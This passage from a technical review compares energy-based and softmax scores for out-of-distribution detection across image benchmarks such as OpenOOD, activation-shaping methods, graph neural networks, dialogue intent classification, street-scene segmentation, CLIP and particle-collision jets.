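The largest logit does better than softmax on nine of the eleven sets. For the Places365 classifier, the average rises from 0.76 to 0.86, but blobs account for much of that, and without them it rises from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain is only 0.03 on Places69, the set most like the training data. (For ImageNet-1K, the paper prints a softmax average of 0.852, but its six rows average 0.838.)

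KL matching stores the average softmax output for each predicted class and scores an image by the divergence of its softmax output from the closest average. It uses only softmax probabilities, yet on average it matches or beats using the largest logit as the score. The weakness of softmax scores at this scale therefore comes from using only the top probability, and a score can avoid it without using the overall level of the logits.

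Hendrycks and colleagues also tested classifiers for photographs with several labelled objects. The largest logit had AUROCs of 0.909 on PASCAL VOC and 0.903 on MS-COCO. The average logit, which ranks images the same way energy does at a very high temperature, had AUROCs of 0.479 and 0.555, respectively.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD on OpenOOD

The outliers in that study were mostly noise, textures and scenes. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, adds harder ones. Its near-OOD sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories in the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. It is hard to say which outliers resemble ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how well detectors did on them. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore low partly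 because the sets that detectors did worse on were labeled near-OOD.

The next table reports false alarms using OpenOOD's version of FPR95, the share of in-distribution images rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The figures for the two CIFAR sets and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset, come from the OpenOOD leaderboard as reprinted in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026). The ImageNet-1K figures are averages of the results that Gursoy and Mansard give for each outlier set. The best-score column covers the methods in OpenOOD's own results that work on an ordinary trained classifier.

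| Training data | Outliers | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy | AUROC, best score | False alarms, softmax | False alarms, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.906 (nearest neighbours) | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.935 (ViM) | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.811 (largest logit) | 54.8% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.829 (relative Mahalanobis) | 58.7% | 56.6% |
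| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.837 (softmax, adjusted temperature) | 54.8% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.939 (ASH) | 35.4% | 34.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.782 (ASH) | 65.7% | 68.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.957 (ASH) | 51.5% | 38.4% |

With 1,000 classes, energy still outperforms softmax on far-OOD images, and by more than on CIFAR-10. It has no such advantage on near-OOD images, where its AUROC is higher only for CIFAR-100, by 0.006, and it raises more false alarms than softmax on all four training sets. The largest logit has the same limitation, with AUROCs of 0.765 on near-OOD and 0.896 on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K.

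Changing the training can help more than changing the score, though mainly on small datasets. With CIFAR-10, LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logit vector during training, reached 0.923 on near-OOD images and 0.967 on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K it reached 0.746 and 0.915, and the near-OOD result was worse than that of plain energy. Outlier Exposure raised the near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 to 0.883, but its auxiliary images resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Its far-OOD result was only 0.814.

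OpenOOD includes no trained energy models because Zhang and colleagues knew of no generative detector that had worked at this scale. The more recent transformer energy model, TEM, was tested on two of the same outlier sets. Its AUROC was about the same as that of the ResNet-50's energy score on iNaturalist (0.904 against 0.906) but far lower on Textures (0.687 against 0.887).

### The same score on four networks

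The ImageNet-1K figures above are for one ResNet-50. Gursoy and Mansard ran the same tests on a newer convolutional network (RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The table gives average AUROCs and includes a third score, GEN, which computes a generalised form of entropy from the softmax probabilities.

| Network | Near, softmax | Near, energy | Near, GEN | Far, softmax | Far, energy | Far, GEN |
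|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| RegNet | 0.826 | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.917 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.735 | 0.624 | 0.763 | 0.860 | 0.790 | 0.913 |
| Swin-T | 0.768 | 0.732 | 0.790 | 0.863 | 0.813 | 0.910 |

On near-OOD images, the energy score is about 0.06 better than softmax with RegNet but 0.11 worse with ViT-B/16. The choice of network matters more here than the choice between the two scores. Classification accuracy is no guide to choosing the network, since OpenOOD's ViT-B and Swin-T classify about 81% of ImageNet images correctly and its ResNet-50 only 76%.

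GEN beats energy in all eight comparisons. Liu and colleagues had justified energy on the grounds that it keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, but at this scale, making better use of the softmax output improves detection more. On the transformers, including the overall logit level may even make detection worse.

These four networks differ in both architecture and training, so the table can't separate the effects of the two. Zhang and colleagues varied only the training. Training a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each training image, raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.760 to 0.775 for softmax and from 0.782 to 0.822 for ASH. RegMixup, another training method, raised the softmax result on ImageNet-200 from 0.833 to 0.841 but lowered ASH's from 0.824 to 0.794. They also compared two transformers of the same size, and the one with a simple classifier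 on DINOv2's features did better than the one trained only on ImageNet in every test of softmax and the largest logit.

### ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE

Four well-known methods keep the energy formula but change the features or weights that produce the logits. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, set out the steps:

- ReAct clips large activations. It replaces each feature hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c), where c is a fixed threshold.
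- DICE drops weights. It averages how much each feature contributes to each class over the training data, keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the others to zero.
- ASH, in its best version, sets all but an image's largest features to zero and multiplies the rest by exp(s₁/s₂). Here s₁ is the sum of all the features and s₂ the sum of those it keeps.
- SCALE multiplies every feature by the same factor, exp(s₁/s₂), but sets none to zero.

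Suppose a class gives weight 1 to each of four features. A familiar image has features of 3, 3, 2 and 2, and an outlier has 9, 1, 0 and 0. Both get a logit of 10, so raw energy does not separate them. With a threshold of 3, ReAct leaves the familiar image's logit at 10 and lowers the outlier's to 4. If SCALE counts the top half of the features in s₂, the ratio s₁/s₂ is 10/6 for the familiar image and 10/10 for the outlier, and the logits become 53 and 27. ASH with the same setting gives 32 and 27. DICE instead targets outliers that build up a large logit from many features that normally contribute little to the class.

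Hassan and colleagues measured all four on a ResNet-50, using iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures as outliers. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 64.8% | 0.828 |
| Energy | 57.5% | 0.871 |
| Energy with DICE | 35.7% | 0.909 |
| Energy with ReAct | 30.8% | 0.933 |
| Energy with ASH | 22.8% | 0.951 |
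| Energy with SCALE | 21.9% | 0.953 |

These gains are much larger than the gain from replacing softmax with energy, but they do not carry over to other settings. The next table gives AUROCs on the OpenOOD outlier sets. For the last three networks, each figure is the mean of the near-OOD and far-OOD averages.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
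|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.707 | 0.773 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 | 0.836 | 0.775 | 0.819 |
| DICE | 0.783 | 0.842 | 0.731 | 0.909 | 0.812 | 0.738 | 0.545 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.764 | 0.524 | 0.456 |
| SCALE | 0.826 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.965 | 0.911 | 0.670 | 0.707 |

All four methods make the energy score perform worse on CIFAR-10 and on RegNet. On the transformers, ReAct helps, but ASH performs at about chance or worse. One plausible reason is that a transformer's features, unlike a ResNet's, can be negative, so the ratio s₁/s₂ no longer measures how evenly the activations are spread. That can't explain the results on RegNet, where plain energy was already very good and there was less to correct.

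On the ResNet-50, ReAct's success suggests that a few very large activations make the energy of outliers too low. SCALE's success suggests that raw energy also misses how evenly an image's activations are spread, because a logit only adds up their contributions. SCALE multiplies each image's features by a factor that depends on this spread. Using the same factor for every image would amount to lowering the temperature, which moves energy towards the largest logit and hardly changes the ranking, so the gain must come from differences in the factor between images. SCALE also does better than ASH without removing any activations, so ASH's pruning is probably not what helps.

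### Newer corrections to the energy score

Catalyst, the method of Hassan and colleagues, uses γ × (-E) as its score, where γ is computed from values one step earlier in the network. A convolutional network produces a small grid of values for each feature and then averages the grid to get hᵢ. Catalyst takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each grid, clips it at a threshold, and adds the results over all features to get γ.

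With the mean, this cut the ResNet-50's FPR95 from 57.5% for plain energy to 28.4%, and adding ReAct brought it to 17.0%. The paper's abstract reports a 22.25% improvement, which is relative to SCALE's 21.9% and amounts to about five percentage points. The grid means are the features the classifier already uses, so even their clipped sum improves the energy score a lot. When γ came from the standard deviation or maximum, γ alone beat energy, without any logits. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, under which outliers activate the learned features less.

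Catalyst brought only marginal gains over SCALE in separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and Hassan and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks.

Xu and Yang changed the training instead. They found that a classifier's decisions often depend on a few weights with very large contributions, which an outlier can also trigger. Their method, SPCP, caps each contribution, the product of a weight and a feature, at a threshold λ during both training and inference. The threshold follows a running average of a high percentile of the contributions. The table gives the AUROC of the energy score before and after applying SPCP.

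| Training data | Near, ordinary training | Near, SPCP | Far, ordinary training | Far, SPCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.876 | 0.916 | 0.912 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.809 | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.822 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.915 |

On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate for near-OOD images fell from 61.3% to 31.7%, but the gain nearly disappeared on ImageNet-200. An ablation on CIFAR-100 shows that the cap must be applied during training, because applying it only afterwards, much as ReAct does with activations, lowered the near-OOD AUROC to 0.795. Presumably, a network that has learned to rely on a few strong contributions also depends on them to recognise familiar images.

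Gursoy and Mansard's TriScore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. This subtraction alone lowered the AUROC from 0.818 to 0.813, averaged over the four networks and five outlier sets. The ResNet-50 had the largest drop, from 0.840 to 0.820. Constant offsets between classes are therefore not an important source of error in these networks.

The full TriScore detector combines this energy with measures of how close the image is to a decision boundary and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. Its mean AUROC on unaltered outliers was 0.827, compared with 0.823 for softmax and 0.862 for GEN. Gursoy and Mansard designed it mainly for images altered to fool the classifier. On those images it averaged 0.658, compared with 0.610 for energy. It does not withstand attacks aimed at the detector itself.

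### Flaws in the benchmarks

Some outlier sets contain objects from the classifier's training classes. *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, found that when such images are no longer counted as missed outliers, many detectors work better than researchers had thought. It also found that many combinations of detector and classifier fail even simple tests.

Even a few mislabelled images in an outlier set can make a detector look much worse than it is. Suppose 10% of the set actually shows known objects, and an otherwise perfect detector scores those images like any other in-distribution image. Its AUROC is 0.95. To flag 95% of the outlier set, it has to flag half of the mislabelled images, which means also flagging half of all in-distribution images, a false-positive rate of 50%.

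Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 for their CIFAR tests. They also left out resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, whose visible artefacts make detection trivial. Hassan and colleagues object that OpenOOD's ImageNet test omits difficult images, including SUN, Places and four categories of Textures, among them "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed". But ImageNet has classes for honeycombs and spider webs, so some of these images may be difficult because they are not actually out-of-distribution.

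Tuning is another problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier papers, including those on ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, chose their settings using the test data. OpenOOD has separate validation outliers, but they come from collections that also supply test images (Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR tests and OpenImage-O for the ImageNet tests). This gives methods with settings to tune some advantage over softmax and energy, which have nothing to tune at T = 1. Hassan and colleagues tuned on in-distribution images with added noise instead of real outliers.

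The standard tests also define "in-distribution" narrowly. When Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted, stylised and newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes as in-distribution, the AUROC of softmax fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD images and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD images. Most other detectors also lost more than 0.10 on near-OOD images, because they too flagged unusual pictures of familiar classes as OOD.

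Averages can hide poor results on individual datasets. DICE's mean of 0.545 on Swin-T is close to chance, but it combines 0.770 on Textures with 0.468 on iNaturalist, where DICE tends to rank inputs in the wrong direction. In the study by Hendrycks and colleagues, using the largest logit lowered false alarms on blobs from 59% to 6% for the Places365 classifier but raised them from 26% to 32% for the ImageNet classifier, although the average improved for both.

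A method can improve detection on one benchmark and worsen it on another. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Hassan and colleagues report that adding ASH to the energy score raises average AUROC from 0.942 to 0.960, while OpenOOD reports that it lowers the far-OOD average from 0.912 to 0.785. The two tests share only three outlier datasets, and Hassan and colleagues include the resized LSUN images that OpenOOD rejects. The networks and pruning settings may also differ, and the published averages do not show which difference reverses the result.

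## Energy scores on text, graphs, street scenes and particle collisions

The classifier energy score needs only logits, so it can be computed for any classifier, whatever the type of input. On photographs, its performance depended heavily on the network and the outliers. Other kinds of data present different difficulties. For example, the nodes of a graph are linked, and a street scene needs a separate decision for every pixel.

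### Requests to a dialogue system

A dialogue system sorts each request into one of its known intents, such as checking a bank balance, and should detect requests that fit none of them. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* tests such detection on CLINC, a set of short requests covering 150 intents. The test set has 4,500 requests with known intents and 1,000 without. The classifier is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions.

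The table shows the share of out-of-domain requests that each method flagged (recall) and the F1 score, both in percent. The smaller training set has 50 examples per intent instead of 100.

| Score | Full set, recall | Full set, F1 | Small set, recall | Small set, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 41.4 | 44.9 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.1 | 65.8 | 60.7 | 61.9 |
| Energy | 68.1 | 69.6 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
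| Softmax, with margin loss | 57.3 | 60.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance, with margin loss | 68.4 | 68.7 | 65.1 | 65.7 |
| Energy, with margin loss | 73.9 | 74.1 | 72.8 | 73.0 |

Energy does far better than softmax on both training sets. Recall and F1, unlike AUROC, depend on the threshold. A stricter threshold alone would raise recall but usually lower precision, the share of flagged requests that are out of domain. The published figures imply that energy also has higher precision, about 71% against 49% for softmax on the full set, so a stricter threshold does not explain the whole gain. Energy's lead over the Mahalanobis distance is much smaller, at about four points.

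The margin loss uses 100 labelled out-of-domain requests during training. For a known request x and an out-of-domain request u, it is

max(0, m + E(x) - E(u)), with m = 19.

Liu and colleagues had rejected a penalty on the energy difference because it did not stabilise the energies themselves. It worked well here, but the main results do not include the energy score for a model trained with Liu and colleagues' two margins, so the two losses can only be compared using other scores. With the softmax score, F1 was 60.0 for the difference loss and 56.9 for the two margins. The 100 training requests come from the same collection as the test outliers, so the task is easier than it would be with outliers from another source.

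Energy had no such advantage in a 2025 test on BART, an older language model, small by current standards. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* used a version trained on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The outliers were sentence pairs from SNLI, which is based on image captions, and QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles.

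| Outliers | Softmax, FPR95 | Largest logit, FPR95 | Energy, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| QNLI | 82.6% | 88.4% | 88.3% |

On SNLI, every score is no better than guessing, accepting about as many outliers as in-distribution pairs. One likely reason is that SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the classifier can often label SNLI pairs correctly and wouldn't be expected to produce small logits. CLINC's outliers, by contrast, have no correct answer among the 150 intents. Another possible reason is that the Multi-NLI classifier has only three classes to learn features for. For newer language models, the closest evidence is Barkley and colleagues' result with Qwen3-4B, which used a Gaussian on the features rather than the logits.

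### Linked nodes in a graph

In a citation network, each node is a paper and each link a citation. A graph neural network classifies a node using its own features and those of its neighbours. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, computed an energy from the logits of each node and then averaged it with the energies of its neighbours. Their method, GNNSafe, repeats the update

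new Eᵢ = α Eᵢ + (1 - α) × (average energy of i's neighbours),

usually twice with α = 0.5. It requires no further training.

For example, suppose nodes A, B and C all link to one another, their energies are -2, -2 and -8, and the detector flags energies above -5. If all three are outliers, the detector catches A and B but misses C before any update. One update moves C to ½ × (-8) + ½ × (-2) = -5, and A and B to ½ × (-2) + ½ × (-5) = -3.5. A second update moves C to -4.25 and the others to about -3.9, so the detector catches all three.

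The update helps here because the neighbours share an origin, so averaging corrects an error at one node while keeping the difference between sources. If C were instead an in-distribution node linked to two outliers, the same averaging would cause a false alarm on a node that plain energy correctly accepts. Too many updates also make detection worse, because the energies in a connected graph all drift towards the same value. In Wu and colleagues' tests, AUROC first rose and then fell as the number of updates grew from 1 to 64.

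In some of their benchmarks, no outlier links to an in-distribution node. Two of the three tests on the citation network Cora, for example, take the outliers from a separate, artificially altered graph. Averaging raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.875 with altered links and from 0.862 to 0.934 with altered features. In the third test, the outliers were papers from left-out classes in the same graph, and the AUROC rose only from 0.914 to 0.928. Plain energy left less room for improvement there, and links between outliers and in-distribution papers probably also limited the gain.

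*What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) compares these scores with newer methods, including the paper's own method, TIDE, on seven datasets. The table gives AUROCs averaged over several outlier sets for each graph.

| Graph | Softmax | Energy | GNNSafe | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.826 | 0.831 | 0.912 | 0.956 |
| Citeseer | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.849 | 0.923 |
| Pubmed | 0.788 | 0.793 | 0.938 | 0.974 |
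| Amazon | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Coauthor | 0.957 | 0.966 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Twitch | 0.336 | 0.512 | 0.663 | 0.897 |
| Arxiv | 0.639 | 0.642 | 0.706 | 0.727 |

Plain energy beats softmax on all seven graphs, but by less than 0.01 on six of them. On the seventh, Twitch, where the outliers are users from other regions, it only raises the result from worse than chance to chance. Averaging energy over neighbours adds between 0.01 and 0.15. For five of the graphs, the softmax and plain energy figures match those from 2023, so they are not new measurements.

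TIDE uses the same averaged energy as GNNSafe but trains the classifier differently. An information bottleneck encourages the network to keep only the information that helps it predict the label. Two extra networks, one for node features and one for links, absorb signals that come from only one of these inputs, and the detector discards both after training. On Twitch, the bottleneck without averaging had an AUROC of 0.706, better than GNNSafe's 0.663. On Cora, GNNSafe did better, with 0.912 compared with 0.869 for the bottleneck.

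Auxiliary outliers helped even more on Twitch. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier with users from one more region as outliers, plain energy reached 0.845 and the averaged version reached 0.954. Those users probably resembled the test outliers, since both groups came from other regional graphs of the same site.

### Graphs whose neighbours differ

In some graphs, linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. If the outliers are classes left out of training, such a graph has many links between outliers and in-distribution nodes, so averaging does harm. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* that existing graph detectors did worse on these graphs than detectors that ignore links.

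Chen and colleagues' method, DeGEM, uses a graph network to turn each node and its surroundings into a feature vector. It then trains an energy model to learn the density of these vectors using Langevin sampling, instead of averaging energies. Working with vectors avoids sampling links, which have no gradient to follow because they are either present or absent. Chen and colleagues report average AUROC gains over earlier methods of 6.71% on graphs where neighbouring nodes are similar and 20.29% on graphs where they are dissimilar.

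On graphs where neighbouring nodes tend to be similar, a trained energy model has no clear advantage over the energy of a well-trained classifier. Wang and colleagues compared DeGEM, a trained energy model, with TIDE, which uses a classifier's energy, on altered versions of Cora and Pubmed. TIDE did better when the links had changed (0.952 against 0.920 on Cora, 0.973 against 0.954 on Pubmed), and DeGEM did better when the features had changed (0.987 against 0.979 on Cora, 0.996 against 0.974 on Pubmed).

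Another remedy is to keep the averaging but give more weight to neighbours with similar energies. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Graph OOD Detection via Plug-and-Play Energy-based Evaluation and Propagation*, make each weight proportional to exp(1 - |Eᵢ - Eⱼ|) and include the node itself in the average. In the three-node example, C's energy would change only from -8 to -7.97. That prevents the false alarm if C is in-distribution but leaves C undetected if it is an outlier, and the two cases cannot be distinguished from energies alone.

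### Pixels in street scenes

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image, so each pixel has its own logits and energy. In *Energy-Aware NECO*, Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026) trained such a network on 19 classes and used pixels from all other labelled classes as outliers.

They combined energy with a geometric score based on an earlier method called NECO. If h is a pixel's feature vector, μ the average in-distribution vector and P a projection onto the main directions in which in-distribution features vary, the score is

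‖P(h - μ)‖ / ‖h - μ‖.

A value near 1 means the pixel differs from the average only in familiar ways. Scaling h - μ does not change the ratio, so the score does not distinguish a weak response from a strong one in the same direction. Energy usually does, because it depends on the size of the logits. Zhang and colleagues standardised both scores on in-distribution images, then weighted the geometry score 0.6 and the energy score 0.4.

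| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ensemble entropy | 0.8124 |
| Energy alone | 0.8171 |
| Geometry alone | 0.8280 |
| Geometry and energy | 0.8539 |

The ensemble baseline measures how uncertain the averaged predictions of several networks are, so it needs several times as much computation. Energy roughly matches it with a single network, and the combination beats both of its parts. But when the detector had to catch 98% of outlier pixels, a setting that matters for a vehicle, the ensemble raised fewer false alarms than the combination.

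These results come from miniMUAD, a small subset of a driving dataset, and the paper does not report how much they vary across repeated training runs. Pixels from the same object tend to get similar scores, so even a very large number of outlier pixels may come from only a few independent objects. The gap of 0.005 between energy and the ensemble could easily be chance. The comparison also leaves out the softmax confidence of a single network, so it does not show whether energy is better than other scores that need the same amount of compute.

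Zhang and colleagues suggest smoothing the scores over neighbouring pixels in future work. This would be much like GNNSafe's averaging over linked nodes. It should help inside an object but could do harm at its edges, where some neighbouring pixels lie outside the object.

### Images matched with text

CLIP can classify images without training on labelled examples. It computes the cosine similarity between an image and each of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", then divides by a temperature to get the logits. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *ΔEnergy* that plain energy works poorly with CLIP, and proposed scoring each image by how much the energy changes when the best-matching description is removed.

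The method sets the highest similarity to zero, recomputes the energy and records the increase. It repeats this with only the second-highest similarity set to zero, then averages the two increases. A larger average indicates a more normal image, because removing a strong match should raise the energy considerably.

The main test treated a random 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and the rest as outliers. A harder version replaced the images of known classes with sketches, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs, which the detector should still accept.

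| Score | Ordinary images, FPR95 | Ordinary images, AUROC | Changed images, FPR95 | Changed images, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.7% | 0.769 | 83.9% | 0.672 |
| Largest similarity | 69.1% | 0.803 | 79.8% | 0.705 |
| Softmax | 51.7% | 0.856 | 69.2% | 0.786 |
| ΔEnergy | 46.4% | 0.871 | 67.2% | 0.787 |

ΔEnergy is much better than energy but only slightly better than softmax, and the formula explains why. With the temperature of 0.01 that Zhu and colleagues used, it simplifies to

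ΔEnergy ≈ -½ [log(1 - p₁) + log(1 - p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest softmax probabilities. The approximation ignores a term of 1 next to a sum of exponentials, and at a similarity of 0.25 a single exponential already exceeds 10¹⁰. ΔEnergy is therefore practically a softmax score.

Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 with three descriptions, and another has 0.25, 0.23 and 0.20. Their energies are -30.1 and -25.1, but ΔEnergy is about 1.1 for both. ΔEnergy discards the overall level of the logits, which Liu and colleagues had considered the advantage of energy over softmax. A higher top similarity therefore does not by itself guarantee a larger ΔEnergy, although Zhu and colleagues present a theorem that it does.

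The level of the logits is informative in some networks built on CLIP. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a CLIP network used as an ImageNet classifier accepted 56.4% of Textures images as in-distribution when scored by energy and 65.7% when scored by softmax. A larger version accepted 46.2% and 54.3%, respectively. The Textures images are far-OOD surfaces, whereas Zhu and colleagues used new classes from the same collection of photographs. Both the choice of outliers and how the network produces its logits may contribute to the difference in results.

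### Unusual particle collisions

At the Large Hadron Collider, colliding protons produce sprays of particles called jets. Nearly all are ordinary jets from quarks and gluons, and physicists want to find rare jets from other processes without knowing in advance what they look like. Cheng and Courville (2023), in *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics*, trained an energy model on 300,000 simulated ordinary jets. The model's energy is the statistical quantity used throughout this literature, not the physical energy of a collision.

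The input lists each particle's momentum across the beam and its two position coordinates. A transformer processes all the particles and adds up their features, so the order of the particles does not matter. Training follows Du and Mordatch's recipe, with a replay buffer and 24 Langevin steps per update. The noise is again about 90 times too weak for correct sampling.

Cheng and Courville also trained a JEM-style joint model that classifies ordinary, W and top jets. The baselines are two variational autoencoders (VAEs). The table gives AUROCs, averaged over five runs for the energy and joint models.

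| Model and score | Top jets | Hypothetical heavy Higgs |
|---|---|---|
| VAE with a penalty on mass dependence | 0.593 | 0.481 |
| VAE trained with auxiliary outliers | 0.744 | 0.625 |
| Energy model, energy | 0.679 | 0.794 |
| Energy model, gradient length | 0.628 | 0.738 |
| Joint model, energy | 0.703 | 0.815 |
| Joint model, gradient length | 0.679 | 0.722 |
| Joint model, probability of an ordinary jet | 0.940 | 0.865 |

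The Higgs column is the fairer test of detection because top jets are one of the joint model's training classes, and Cheng and Courville suggest using the AUROC on top jets to monitor training for detection. On the Higgs jets, the energy model clearly beats both VAEs, and its standard deviation across runs is only 0.03. Elflein and colleagues' contrastive divergence models on CIFAR-10 were far less stable. Adding class labels improved the result by 0.02, which is smaller than the energy model's standard deviation. Gradient length did worse than energy in both models, whereas Grathwohl and colleagues found the opposite for JEM on images.

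The class probability had the highest AUROC, but physicists cannot easily use it because it depends strongly on a jet's mass. They often look for a new particle by searching for a bump in the distribution of masses. A score that favours certain masses reshapes the background and can hide a real bump or create a false one. The energy was almost independent of mass. Cheng and Courville suggest that negative sampling already covers heavy jets during training, so that mass alone does not make a jet look unusual, but they did not test this.

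### Where plain energy was enough

Plain classifier energy was clearly better than softmax only on the dialogue requests. On graphs it was nearly level with softmax, and the large gains came from averaging over neighbours, different training or auxiliary outliers. On street scenes it worked about as well as an ensemble, and combining it with feature geometry improved it. It did much worse than softmax on CLIP's similarities, where removing the overall level of the logits helped, and no logit score was useful on BART's sentence pairs. On jets, the trained energy model ranked both kinds of signal in the right direction using energy alone, as density models have mostly done on tabular data.
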